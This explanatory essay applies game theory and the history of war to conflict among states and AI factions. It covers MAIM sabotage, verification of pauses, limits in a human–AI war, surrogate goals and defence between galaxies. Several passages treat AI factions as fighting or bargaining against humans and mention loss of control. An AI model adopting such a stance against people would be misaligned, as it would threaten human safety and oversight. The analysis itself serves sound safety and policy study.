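False evidence can be dangerous even when nobody intends to deceive. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, Biddle (2026) recounts a CNN story about an American military analyst who used a language model to write an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. The intelligence report indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the American military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

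Even when everyone knows who attacked, each bystander would rather leave the punishment to others. Suppose punishing an attacker takes 10 units of resources, and each of eight bystanders would gain the equivalent of 4 units from the deterrence. Together they would gain 32, but a bystander that acted alone would use 10 units to gain 4. They could solve this by agreeing that each will contribute an eighth of the resources if all the others do. But then a single refusal would stop the punishment, so an attacker might need to bribe only one of them.

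Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes a public agreement that anyone who gains by breaking a treaty on superintelligence should lose more than they gained. If the chance of punishment is only 50 per cent, the penalty for an attack worth 20 has to be above 40. Manheim hopes the agreement would also guide how a future superintelligence treats whoever broke the treaty to build it. That would spare today's rivals from having to punish each other, but they would have to believe that the superintelligence would care about the agreement.

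### Factions with backups and unfamiliar values

Backups make a faction hard to eliminate, so an attack meant to destroy it permanently will probably fail. But a faction with backups also has less to fear from retaliation. If it can restore itself so easily that it loses only 5 units from retaliation instead of 100, even certain retaliation will not deter it from an attack that gains it 20. Backups may therefore discourage wars of annihilation while encouraging smaller wars over computers or territory.

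A threat also has to endanger something the target values. Nuclear deterrence works partly because governments care about their citizens and cities. An AI that wants to make paperclips would care about losing its factories only if that reduced the number of paperclips it could eventually make. If it expected to spread across a galaxy, losing everything it had on Earth might reduce that number only slightly. A rival could then deter it only by threatening its expansion, which would be harder, especially between civilisations that know little about each other.

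Other values are easy to threaten. If a faction cares deeply about people's welfare, its rivals might get the most leverage by threatening to make people suffer, and a rival that cared nothing for people might make that threat without hesitation. Nobody is hurt as long as the threat works. But if deterrence has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing each year, the chance it fails at least once is about 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years. For factions that last that long, the harm from carrying out a threat matters as much as how well the threat deters.

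One proposed safeguard is a *surrogate goal*. A faction gives itself an extra goal that is harmless to thwart, such as preventing anyone from making a particular kind of useless object, and responds to threats against that goal as it would to threats against people. Rivals can then threaten to make the objects instead of threatening to hurt people, and if deterrence fails and they carry out the threat, nobody suffers. For this to work, rivals must believe that the faction takes the new goal seriously, and must find the goal at least as easy to threaten as people.

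### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The main proposal for deterrence between states building advanced AI is *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Under MAIM, if one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals sabotage the project before it can succeed. The sabotage would begin with covert interference and could escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and eventually attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

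Hendrycks and colleagues think such deterrence would arise naturally but would need to be maintained. States would tell each other what would provoke each step. One suggested trigger is an *intelligence recursion*, in which thousands of AIs carry out AI research without human involvement. States would also develop ways to inspect each other's projects, and would build data centres far from cities so that attacking a data centre would not kill civilians.

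MAIM relies mainly on denial, with rivals acting before a project succeeds, whereas the nuclear doctrine it is named after, mutual assured destruction, relies on retaliating afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They argue that the threat of sabotage can deter a state even if it would never find out who was responsible. Retaliating afterwards might also be impossible. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, whoever first builds an AGI that does what its makers want dominates the loser completely, so the loser cannot strike back.

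Critics object that the threshold for sabotage is unclear. MIRI points out that AI takes over research gradually, so a state can advance without taking any single step that clearly justifies an attack. Recursive AI development might also move too fast for rivals to respond. MAIM is supposed to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but they may need inspections to know when to carry out the threat of sabotage.

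AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) examines how well rivals can see each other's progress in AI. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms are harder to spot. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed much less computing power than its American competitors. A state that stockpiles chips for an ordinary cloud service might also appear to be building a superintelligence. If it feared being misjudged in this way, it might attack first.

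Even good intelligence could produce many false alarms. Suppose 5 per cent of large AI projects are dangerous, and a state's spies flag 90 per cent of those but also 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Only about a third of the flagged projects would be dangerous, so if the state sabotaged all of them, most of its targets would be harmless.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also argue that deterrence does not require a precise threshold. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be. They add that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

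These replies are fairly persuasive about thresholds, but they do not settle whether sabotage would work. MIRI expects it to cause only delays, because developers can restart training from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If denial is not enough, states may turn to punishment, which is more likely to escalate.

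RAND researchers quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. If dominance is worth 1,000 to a state and the project costs 50, continuing is worthwhile unless sabotage has more than a 95 per cent chance of stopping it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can help even if it doesn't stop a determined state, because that state would have to spend resources protecting its project and might choose less risky methods than a recursion to avoid provoking an attack.

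In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) see a possible role for carefully designed deterrence, but warn that it would become much less stable if projects became resistant to cyberattacks, because only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

In late 2026, it was still debated whether a state would attack a rival to stop its AI development. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is close. But if a state could see that a rival's AIs were rapidly improving themselves, Rendall and colleagues think it might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They recommend that the United States work on AI safety, alone and with other countries, and avoid provoking a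 race.

An agreed pause would still depend on deterrence, because each side would need time to respond if the other cheated. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this with a leader six months ahead of its rival. The rival would need 12 months of secret work to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months after two years, because computing power keeps growing. The two sides need more monitoring as the time to respond shrinks, and in Gan's example the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months.

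| Terms of the pause | How long both sides gain from keeping it |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both sides also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

These figures come from an illustrative scenario, not a forecast, but they suggest that a long pause would need much cheaper monitoring or other changes to its terms. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, for example, proposes a five-year pause by the United States and China.

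## How a war that has begun stays limited

When deterrence fails, factions must decide how hard to fight. They may hold back some weapons even without a treaty or mutual trust. Many animals show similar restraint when they fight over mates or territory. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and a mule deer will not strike an opponent that turns away and exposes its side.

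*The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) used game theory to show how restraint in a fight can benefit the animal that holds back. Biologists used to explain this restraint as good for the species, but the paper pointed out that natural selection works mainly on individuals. A snake that bit its rivals ought to leave more offspring than one that only wrestled, unless holding back is good for the snake itself.

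### Hawks, doves and retaliators

Maynard Smith's simplest model of fighting has two strategies. As a review in the London Review of Books explains, a hawk fights dangerously, while a dove fights only in ritual form and retreats from a hawk. Suppose the winner gains *V* and a hawk that loses to another hawk suffers an injury costing *C*. Two hawks each expect (*V* − *C*) ÷ 2, and two doves each expect *V* ÷ 2. A hawk that meets a dove gets *V*, and the dove gets nothing. If *h* is the share of hawks in the population, then

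hawk's average = *h* × (*V* − *C*) ÷ 2 + (1 − *h*) × *V*

dove's average = (1 − *h*) × *V* ÷ 2

Hawks do well when they are rare, because they mostly meet doves, and badly when they are common. Hawks and doves have the same average payoff when *h* = *V* ÷ *C*. With *V* at 40 and *C* at 100, the population settles at 40 per cent hawks, and 16 per cent of meetings are dangerous fights between two hawks. Both types then average 12. They would average 20 if all were doves, but a lone hawk among doves would get 40, so an all-dove population would not last.

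If the value of the prize, *V*, is greater than the harm from losing a fight, *C*, a hawk, which escalates, does better than a dove, which backs down, against either opponent, so everyone escalates. If *V* is less than *C*, an evolving population settles where a fraction *V* ÷ *C* are hawks. Factions that reason instead of evolving reach the same equilibrium if each escalates with probability *V* ÷ *C*. Good backups lower *C* and large prizes raise *V*, so both make escalation more likely.

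The model leaves out a strategy that matters a great deal, which is to fight gently until the opponent escalates. Maynard Smith and Price included it in a computer simulation with five strategies:

- Mouse never fights dangerously and flees from any opponent that does.
- Hawk always fights dangerously.
- Bully attacks dangerously but backs down if the opponent keeps hitting back.
- Retaliator fights dangerously only in reply.
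- Prober-Retaliator behaves like Retaliator, but occasionally tries a dangerous move and continues if the opponent does not respond in kind.

Each dangerous move had a 10 per cent chance of causing serious injury. A win added 60 points to a contestant's score and a serious injury subtracted 100, with small adjustments for scratches and time saved. The computer ran 2,000 contests for each pairing. The table shows each strategy's average score in three populations.

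| Strategy | Among Hawks | Among Retaliators | Among Mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 19.5 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| Hawk | −19.5 | −18.1 | 80.0 |
| Bully | 4.9 | 11.9 | 80.0 |
| Retaliator | −22.3 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| Prober-Retaliator | −20.1 | 26.9 | 56.7 |

A population of Hawks is unstable, because a Mouse among them does better by running away. In a population of Retaliators, no strategy does better than Retaliator, so limited fighting can last. Mice do equally well there, though, so their numbers can grow by chance. Once they exceed 7 per cent of the population, probing becomes advantageous and Prober-Retaliators take over. A faction that never answers an escalation can therefore make the world more dangerous for others.

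Total war becomes the best strategy in this model if either of two numbers changes. If a single dangerous move causes serious injury 90 per cent of the time instead of 10, the victim can rarely retaliate, so striking first is better. Hawk also wins if retreating is as harmful as being injured, as it would be for an animal that fights only once in its life. A faction that expects annihilation if it gives way is in the same position. Restraint depends on the loser being able to retreat and compete again.

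Maynard Smith and Price also looked at contests in which neither side can seriously injure the other, so whoever is willing to go on longer wins. No fixed limit is stable, because if everyone gave up after losing 30 units, a faction prepared to lose 31 would always win. In the stable pattern, the sides vary their limits unpredictably, and the probability of choosing a limit near *x* is proportional to e^(−*x*/*V*), where *V* is the value of the prize. If the prize is worth 40 units, each side wins half the time and loses 20 on average, so together they lose as much as the prize is worth. In about 14 per cent of contests, both sides lose more than 40. Wars between factions with excellent backups might be like this, with nobody dying but the fighting going on until the sides have lost as much as they were fighting over.

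### Lines that both sides can see

A retaliator has to recognise an escalation when it happens. Maynard Smith and Price suggest that it is easier for evolution to produce a snake that never uses its fangs in certain fights than one that uses them only up to an exact intensity. The limits people set in war also tend to be all or nothing. If two sides accept a little poison gas, each can use slightly more than last time, and there is no obvious point at which to object. A total ban on gas is much easier to police. Germany and Britain both had large stocks of gas in the Second World War and did not use it against each other on the battlefield.

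Schelling explained such limits with *focal points*, answers that stand out enough that people expect each other to choose them. If players must all name the same positive number without talking, they tend to pick 1. He thought warring sides find stopping places in much the same way, at rivers, shorelines and national borders, or at the distinction between nuclear and conventional explosives. Most of these lines are somewhat arbitrary, and nobody has to negotiate them. An island works well as a boundary because a line across its middle would look like a temporary halt, while an attack over the water is plainly a new step.

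Goldstein, whose paper on war between humans and AIs gives the argument a formal shape, treats the choice between limited and total war as a *stag hunt*, a game in which cooperation pays only if the other side cooperates too. If both sides limit the war, each gets 0.4. If both fight without limits, each gets 0.1. A side that fights without limits while the other holds back gets 0.3 and leaves the other with nothing. A side that thinks there is a probability *q* that its enemy will hold back should do the same if

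0.4*q* ≥ 0.3*q* + 0.1 × (1 − *q*)

which means *q* must be at least one half. Both limited war and total war are equilibria, and a visible line helps by raising each side's confidence above that threshold.

The threshold is harder to reach with many factions. Suppose ten are at war and one breach by any of them makes the war total for all. For an even chance that the other nine all hold back, each faction would need to be about 93 per cent sure of each one. So limits are more likely to last in a war among many factions if a breach by one pair does not free the rest from their limits.

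### What an AI might lack

Goldstein argues that a war between humans and AIs would lack many of the usual limits. A limit usually lasts because each side has something similar to lose. Armies spare enemy civilians partly so that the enemy will spare theirs, but if any AI system can be put to military use, there may be no AI civilians to spare in return. An AI may have no cities or farmland either. Its data centres may stand inside human cities, where nobody could attack them without killing many people. Biological weapons don't affect software, so an AI would gain nothing from a mutual ban on them. Reciprocity would also be difficult because each side would have to judge which responses were equivalent.

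Most of Goldstein's remedies are meant to create the missing symmetry. People could build civilian AIs that are clearly distinct from military ones, or give AIs a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica, so that a war could be about its borders. The physicist Leo Szilard proposed in 1955 that nuclear powers publish "price lists" for each other's cities. Goldstein adapts the idea by matching each human city to a particular computing cluster, so that an attacker would know beforehand what it would lose in return.

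The argument is strongest on reciprocity. It is weaker on whether AIs would recognise human limits, because the human writing they are trained on says a great deal about borders, truces and the Geneva Conventions. An AI could use this to predict which limits people expect, even if it has no civilians of its own. The two sides could also exchange different kinds of restraint. If AIs spared hospitals and humans spared the AIs' power supply, that may be enough, provided both sides value what they get. A civilisation that arose separately would not have learned about these limits from human writing.

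One reader of Goldstein's introduction objected that it assumes a united human side and a united AI side. Goldstein answers that the analysis requires only one AI, or several acting together, with enough power to compete with states. But if there are several AI factions, the divisions among them matter as much as the division between AIs and people, and AI factions may be more alike in what they have to lose. Another reader compared the danger to a hurricane, with which nobody can negotiate. If one side is that much stronger, none of these limits would protect the weaker side, which would have nothing to threaten in return.

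Between machines, a useful limit would have to be easy to see from outside, hard to cross by small steps and valuable to both sides. A ban on attacking the channel the two sides use to talk meets all three conditions. A rule against destroying stored archives, but not running machines, might also meet them, since a faction whose archives survive can be restored after it loses. That would make retreat less damaging, which restraint required in the animal simulation. A ban on rewriting the goals of captured copies would be just as valuable, but rivals could hardly check it, because the captor can rewrite them in private. For factions with nothing else in common, the best candidates are probably never using a given weapon and not going past whatever line the fighting has already reached, since both sides can observe these limits without sharing a culture.

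### Fighting as a way of finding out

Even a war without agreed limits can stop early. Wagner (2000), in *Bargaining and War*, observes that nearly all wars end because the sides agree to stop, not because one can no longer fight. If so, fighting is part of the bargaining rather than an alternative to it. This matters most for wars that begin because one side does not know how strong the other is.

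Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be weak or strong, and A wins each battle with a probability of 0.7 against a weak B and 0.4 against a strong one. If A loses the first battle, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

chance that B is strong = (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.67

If A loses four of the first five battles, the chance that B is strong is 90 per cent. In the earlier example with private information, A gambled on a low offer unless it was more than 60 per cent sure that B was strong, so one defeat would be enough to change A's mind.

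Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, models a war in which two sides fight over a series of military objectives, one battle at a time, and exchange offers between battles. A weak side cannot fake strength for long, because it keeps losing. But Slantchev finds that the offers reveal more than the battles do, because luck affects every battle, while a side that turns down a reasonable offer, knowing that it will have to fight again, reveals something about its strength. The war becomes pointless once the sides roughly agree on how likely each outcome is, so a side may settle without believing that it is beaten.

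The same reasoning explains why a weak state might attack a stronger one that it has no hope of conquering. If the stronger state slightly overestimates how tough the weak state is, a short war followed by a settlement can leave the weak state better off.

Slantchev (2006), in a correction to *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, reports a mistake in the proof that offers quickly reveal whether an opponent is weak, moderately strong or strong. If the sides are very patient, a moderately strong side would rather imitate a strong one by making a demand it knows the other side will reject. The other side then learns nothing from that demand and has to make its own offer to find out how strong its opponent is. This is a reason to expect longer wars among patient factions, and many AI factions might be patient.

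*Fighting rather than Bargaining* (Fearon 2007) raises a more basic objection, that in nearly every war the sides fight for long periods without making any offer the other might accept. Fearon argues that they do so because accepting an offer reveals weakness. Suppose a government offers a rebel group a third of the disputed territory. If only a weak group would accept that, the government has a reason to cut the offer as soon as the group says yes. The group foresees this and keeps fighting. The difficulty is again commitment, and factions that could bind themselves to honour an accepted offer would have shorter wars.

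Learning also does little to stop a preventive war, because the declining faction may have known the odds perfectly from the start.

### Why informed sides may keep fighting

Slantchev's *The Power to Hurt* (2003) shows that two sides can fight for a while even if they know everything about each other, could have made peace from the start and gain nothing by fighting. This can happen because many settlements are acceptable, and each side fears that if it seeks peace first, it will get the worst of these settlements.

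In the basic bargaining example, A and B both preferred any settlement that gave A between 0.5 and 0.75 of the prize. Suppose both expect to settle with A getting 0.625 after one battle, in which each will lose the equivalent of 0.05. They also expect that if A asks for peace before the battle, B will hold out until A accepts 0.5, and that if B asks first, B will have to concede 0.75. A therefore expects 0.575 from fighting and 0.5 from asking for peace, while B expects 0.325 from fighting and 0.25 from asking. So both fight, although the same settlement without the battle would leave each of them 0.05 better off.

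The fear of looking weak can sustain more fighting when the range of possible settlements is wide, as it is when each side can do the other a lot of damage. Slantchev concludes that losing the ability to hurt the enemy is a major reason to stop fighting, separate from the odds of winning. A mediator might help, without disadvantaging either side, by proposing a settlement first so that neither has to ask for one.

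### Raising the risk for both sides

When two sides could destroy each other, neither can credibly threaten to do it on purpose. But a side can take steps that make disaster more likely and wait for the other to give way, which is called *brinkmanship*. *The dynamics of nuclear brinkmanship* (Powell, 2009) explains that no state ever threatens to cause the disaster deliberately, only to create some risk of it.

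Suppose a prize is worth 100 to A and 50 to B, and a nuclear war would cost each of them 1,000. A would accept a risk *r* as the price of getting its way if

(1 − *r*) × 100 ≥ *r* × 1,000

so A would run a risk of up to about 9 per cent, and B a risk of up to about 5 per cent. If both know this, B gives way at once and there is no danger. If they don't, each may raise the risk a little at a time to see whether the other will stop. The side that cares more about the prize has the advantage, even if it is weaker. So does a side that can persuade others that it doesn't mind disaster, which is a reason to imitate recklessness. Maynard Smith and Price describe male elephants in musth, a periodic state of aggression, whose faces are stained by a dark fluid that an ordinary elephant cannot fake. Other elephants keep away from them.

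In this account, military strength hardly matters. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, gives it a role by assuming that a state that uses more force is more likely to win but also more likely to lose control. Suppose a challenger that uses a fraction *f* of its forces has a chance *f* of winning a prize worth 100, while the risk of a disaster that would lose it 1,000 grows with the square of *f*. The challenger does best to use all its forces if doing so would carry a 5 per cent risk of disaster, but only a quarter of them if using them all would carry a 20 per cent risk. With a quarter of its forces in use, the actual risk is 1.25 per cent.

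Powell finds that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more determined side. A sharper trade-off between force and risk makes very violent conflicts less likely but small ones more likely, which strategists call the *stability-instability paradox*.

Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, reaches a different conclusion by assuming that the risk comes from time. Every month of fighting is another month in which a radar fault or a misread map could set off a nuclear exchange, and evenly matched sides take longer to finish. In Schram's model

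chance of nuclear exchange = *n* ÷ (*n* + *α* ÷ (*p*(1 − *p*)))

where *n* is the rate at which accidents cause escalation, *p* is the defender's chance of winning a conventional war and *α* measures how quickly such wars end. The table uses an accident rate of 1 per cent a month and sets *α* at 0.025.

| Defender's chance of winning | Expected length of the war | Chance of a nuclear exchange |
|---|---|---|
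| 50% | 9 months | 9% |
| 90% | 3.5 months | 3.5% |
| 99% | 12 days | 0.4% |

Overwhelming force can therefore be the safer choice. Schram thinks this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution of 1956 so quickly, whereas Powell's model fits the restraint that India and Pakistan showed in the Kargil War of 1999. The two models are compatible because total risk depends on both the danger per month and the number of months. If doubling the force used doubles the monthly danger but cuts the war to a third of its length, total risk falls by about a third.

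Schram's model covers only disputes that neither side considers worth a deliberate nuclear strike, which excludes wars of annihilation. A faction about to be eliminated has little more to lose by using its worst weapons, so a quick and overwhelming attack is likely to stay limited only if the victim can expect to survive losing. *Threading the Needle* (2025) similarly argues that conventional force can coerce a nuclear rival if it succeeds without crossing certain thresholds and the side using it also has strong nuclear forces for retaliation.

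### Agreeing on a harmless substitute

Another way to limit a war is to change what the fighting destroys. The surrogate goals described earlier do this for threats, by giving a faction something harmless for its rivals to threaten. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalise the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). In their setting, principals let agents bargain for them and can change the agents' instructions beforehand. A change is a *safe Pareto improvement* if it leaves every principal at least as well off no matter how the agents would have played the original game, so nobody has to predict their play.

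Suppose A and B each send an AI negotiator that can either demand most of a prize or yield. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B's negotiator demands | B's negotiator yields |
|---|---|---|
| A's negotiator demands | −100, −100 (war) | 80, 20 |
| A's negotiator yields | 20, 80 | 50, 50 |

Now A and B agree that if both negotiators demand, each side will destroy some models built for the purpose, which costs it only 5. They also alter the negotiators so that each dislikes this exactly as much as it disliked war. The negotiators have the same choices as before and value the outcomes the same way, so Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that they will play the same way. Three of the four results are unchanged, and the fourth is 95 units better for each side. If each negotiator demands 20 per cent of the time, which is an equilibrium of the original game, the average payoff rises from 44 to 47.8.

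The negotiators must still treat the substitute as a catastrophe. If both knew that a clash meant a loss of only 5, and cared only about that, then in the same kind of equilibrium each would make its demand in 55 per cent of disputes. They would clash in 30 per cent of disputes instead of 4 per cent, and the average payoff would fall to 33.6, lower than under the threat of a real war. Making conflict less destructive can therefore leave both sides worse off if it also makes them bolder.

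Each side also has a reason to cheat. If A's negotiator still demands 20 per cent of the time, B could raise its average from 47.8 to 63 by secretly telling its own negotiator that the models are worthless and that it should always demand. The scheme therefore needs the same kind of inspection as binding agreements between programs, and a side that suspects cheating may go back to threatening real war.

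The factions may also disagree about which substitute to use. One in which A loses 5 and B loses 50 is a safe improvement on war for both, and so is one with those losses reversed. They could fail to agree on either, but they would then be no worse off than if nobody had proposed a substitute.

The proposal helps least in the most dangerous wars. A rival that values its enemy's suffering for its own sake would be worse off if broken models replaced that suffering. A faction that attacks to stop its enemy from growing stronger needs to destroy the enemy's actual factories and computers, so it could accept a substitute only if losing the contest also bound the enemy to disarm.

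## Attack and defence between stars and galaxies

A faction may also be safe from annihilation because attacking it would take more resources than the attacker could gain. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in November 2025 that this would be true of civilisations in different galaxies, and Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours retold the argument in 2026. Suppose one civilisation controls all of the Milky Way and another controls all of Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. Both have invented everything useful that the known laws of physics allow, and both collect energy with *Dyson spheres*, shells or swarms of collectors around stars. Millidge concluded that an attacker would have to use far more resources than a prepared defender, and would probably lose more than it could gain by taking over the ruins.

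If so, several causes of war weaken. A declining civilisation has little reason to start a preventive war against a neighbour that could never conquer it, and allies have little reason to plan how to divide a victim they cannot defeat.

### Lasers

A laser gives no warning, because nothing can arrive before its light. Wiblin estimates that a galaxy's Dyson spheres could aim 10³⁵ watts at one target, roughly 1 per cent of the light of the Milky Way's stars. If Earth absorbed all of that power, it would receive enough energy within about two milliseconds to blow it apart. Wiblin says microseconds, which is too short.

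The attacker must aim using old information, because light from the target takes 2.5 million years to arrive and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to reach the target. Suppose a space habitat far from any star changes its speed by 1 kilometre per second just after the light leaves. When the beam arrives, the habitat could be anywhere within about 17 light years of where the attacker expected it. A 10³⁵-watt beam spread over a disc of that radius would deliver 1.3 watts per square metre, about a thousandth of the intensity of sunlight at Earth.

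The attacker could instead keep the beam narrow and sweep it across the sky. It would take about 220 million years to deliver a billion joules to every square metre of the Milky Way's disc, seen face on. That much energy would boil away about a third of a metre of ice, so getting through ten metres of ice around a habitat would take about six billion years. Even with all of its galaxy's starlight, the attacker would need about 60 million years.

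Millidge assumed that lasers thousands of kilometres across could focus on targets a few hundred kilometres wide. An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, objects that light spreads out too much for this. The width of the spot is about

1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ width of the laser

A laser with a wavelength of one micrometre would have to be about 2 astronomical units (AU) across, or twice the distance from Earth to the Sun, to focus its light onto a spot 100 kilometres wide in the next galaxy. The critique is right that Millidge's lasers are much too small, but its own figure is hundreds or thousands of times too large. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) dismisses lasers at this range, but an arithmetic error makes its beams a thousand times too wide.

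A Dyson sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun would be 2 AU across, so a civilisation that can enclose stars might be able to build a laser that wide. It would have to keep emitters on opposite sides of the sphere aligned to within a fraction of a micrometre.

This correction strengthens Millidge's conclusion, because it makes small moving targets even harder to hit. The defender's lasers work over much shorter distances, where spreading hardly matters. For example, a laser 1 kilometre across can focus on a spot little more than a kilometre wide from one light-hour away.

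The correction doesn't help a defender that stays close to its stars, though. The attacker could spread 10³⁵ watts over an area as wide as Earth's orbit, and the light would still be a billion times as intense as sunlight on Earth, enough to boil away Earth's oceans in less than a minute. To aim the beam, the attacker would need to know the star's speed to within about a millimetre per second, which seems possible for such an advanced civilisation. Changing orbits around a star is therefore not enough to protect a habitat.

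Another objection in the critique is that lasers spread across a galaxy could not coordinate during a battle, because a signal takes up to 100,000 years to cross it. This delay would prevent a sudden change of target but not a planned strike, because each laser could follow a timetable agreed long before.

### Projectiles

An object that hits its target at close to the speed of light needs no explosive. A kilogram moving at 99 per cent of light speed carries as much energy as 131 million tonnes of TNT, according to *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection*. Writers on space war call such weapons *relativistic kill vehicles*.

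Unlike a laser beam, a projectile can carry sensors and small engines, so it can look for targets as it approaches and steer towards a moving habitat. Unguided projectiles would be almost useless, because even a trillion of them, scattered evenly over the face of the Milky Way, would be more than 5,000 AU apart on average.

A projectile is slower than light, so a defender that sees the launch has time to prepare. The warning time is

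distance in light years × (speed of light ÷ speed of projectile − 1)

which comes to about 280,000 years at 90 per cent of light speed and 25,000 years at 99 per cent. A defender that misses the launch may have very little time. If it first sees the projectile one light-hour away, it has less than seven minutes at the lower speed and 36 seconds at the higher one, because the projectile follows closely behind its own light. The critique allows about 4,000 seconds in the slower case, but the first 3,600 have passed before the light reaches the defender.

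A defender can stop a projectile without destroying it. Wiblin explains that a laser can melt its surface, blind its sensors and push it slightly off course, after which it will probably fly through empty space for ever. A sideways push of 25 metres per second makes it miss by 100 kilometres if it is one light-hour away, and 3 millimetres per second is enough at one light year. A projectile that can still steer may correct its course, so the defender also needs to disable its engines or sensors.

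According to the critique, a last-minute push would take a lot of energy, about 10²⁰ joules for a projectile weighing a million tonnes. That is about two months of humanity's current energy use, but only a millionth of the energy that the projectile carries at 90 per cent of light speed, all of which the attacker had to supply at launch.

The number of projectiles is a more serious problem for the defender. With 10³⁵ watts, a perfectly efficient attacker could launch nearly a quintillion one-kilogram projectiles every second. Divided among the Milky Way's roughly 200 billion stars, that is about four million per second for each star. If each deflection takes a millionth of the projectile's energy, the defences around a star like the Sun would need only about a billionth of its light. But they would also need millions of lasers and a system to aim each one.

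The defence therefore depends on spotting small, cold, dark objects early. The defender could place sensors far outside its galaxy and spread thin clouds of dust along the likely routes. At 90 per cent of light speed, a collision with a milligram of dust would release as much energy as 28 tonnes of TNT, which would damage the projectile and reveal its position. The critique suggests that gravitational waves could also reveal hidden weapons, but a projectile coasting at a steady speed produces none. Nobody knows how well an advanced civilisation could hide projectiles from an equally advanced defender, and this is probably the least certain part of Millidge's argument.

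### Invasion ships and self-copying probes

An attacker that wants to occupy a galaxy has to slow down when it arrives. If its rockets expel exhaust at 5 per cent of light speed, stopping from 10 per cent of light speed takes over 6 kilograms of fuel for every kilogram that arrives, and stopping from 50 per cent takes about 59,000 kilograms. Travelling at the lower speed saves fuel, but the ships would take 25 million years to cross 2.5 million light years, and the defender could have more than 22 million years of warning.

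Braking also makes ships visible, because their exhaust points towards the target. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge's prediction that a large fleet would need thousands of years to slow down and would be obvious throughout. The critique objects that a magnetic sail could brake without fuel by pushing against the thin gas between the stars, but Millidge had already replied that the drag would heat the gas and make it glow.

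The argument is weaker for small craft. A one-tonne probe that took 1,000 years to stop from 10 per cent of light speed would release an average of only 14 megawatts, about the output of a few large wind turbines. A single probe might be enough to start an invasion if it could build copies of itself from local material.

*The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* considers self-copying probes the only weapon that could destroy everything in another galaxy. In its model, each probe makes ten copies in 5,000 years, and the swarm takes another 2 to 10 million years to spread through the galaxy. To stop every probe before it arrived, the defender would have to watch a region 300,000 light years across, and a single missed probe could restart the swarm.

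This is less alarming in a galaxy that is already occupied. A probe that landed there would have to mine, build and give off heat for thousands of years without anyone noticing, so the defender would have more than one chance to stop it. Invaders would do better after lasers and projectiles had wrecked the defender's sensors. Wiblin thinks invasion fleets could matter only at that stage of a war.

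The probes might also fail by themselves. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* estimates that cosmic rays would flip each bit of an unprotected probe's memory an average of about eight times during a 25-million-year journey. Error correction could repair this damage, but copying introduces more mistakes. If each copy has a 0.1 per cent chance of containing an error, only 37 per cent of probes will match the original after 1,000 generations. Probes that lost the instruction to attack might multiply faster than those that kept it, and the attacker could create a new rival.

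### How a prepared defender would live

Millidge's defender lives away from its stars, in billions of habitats that each change course at random. It extracts hydrogen from the stars and distributes it to the habitats as fuel. Attacking this civilisation would be, in a phrase that Wiblin quotes, "like trying to punch holes in a fog".

Changing a habitat's speed by 1 kilometre per second takes only about 500,000 joules per kilogram, not counting waste, whereas accelerating a projectile to 90 per cent of light speed takes over 200 billion times as much. According to the critique, attackers only need to predict where targets will be, not watch them continuously. That works for stars and planets, but not for a habitat that changes course at random after the light the attackers see has left it.

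The critique also says that dispersal cannot hide a civilisation, because billions of habitats give off as much heat as one large city using the same energy. This is true, but a distant attacker could learn from the heat only where each habitat used to be. A projectile that was already close could use the heat to find its target, so the habitats would still need defensive lasers.

Habitats could not shelter from lasers behind a large black hole, although Millidge also proposed this. As the critique points out, the black hole's gravity bends passing light inwards, so it can focus a beam on the habitats' hiding place.

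The defender would also keep spare factories and sensors, switched off and cold, where an attacker could not easily find them. It would store copies of its minds in many habitats and keep enough weapons to retaliate after a surprise attack. But even if the defender fired back immediately with lasers, the beams would not reach the attacker until five million years after the attacker's first shot.

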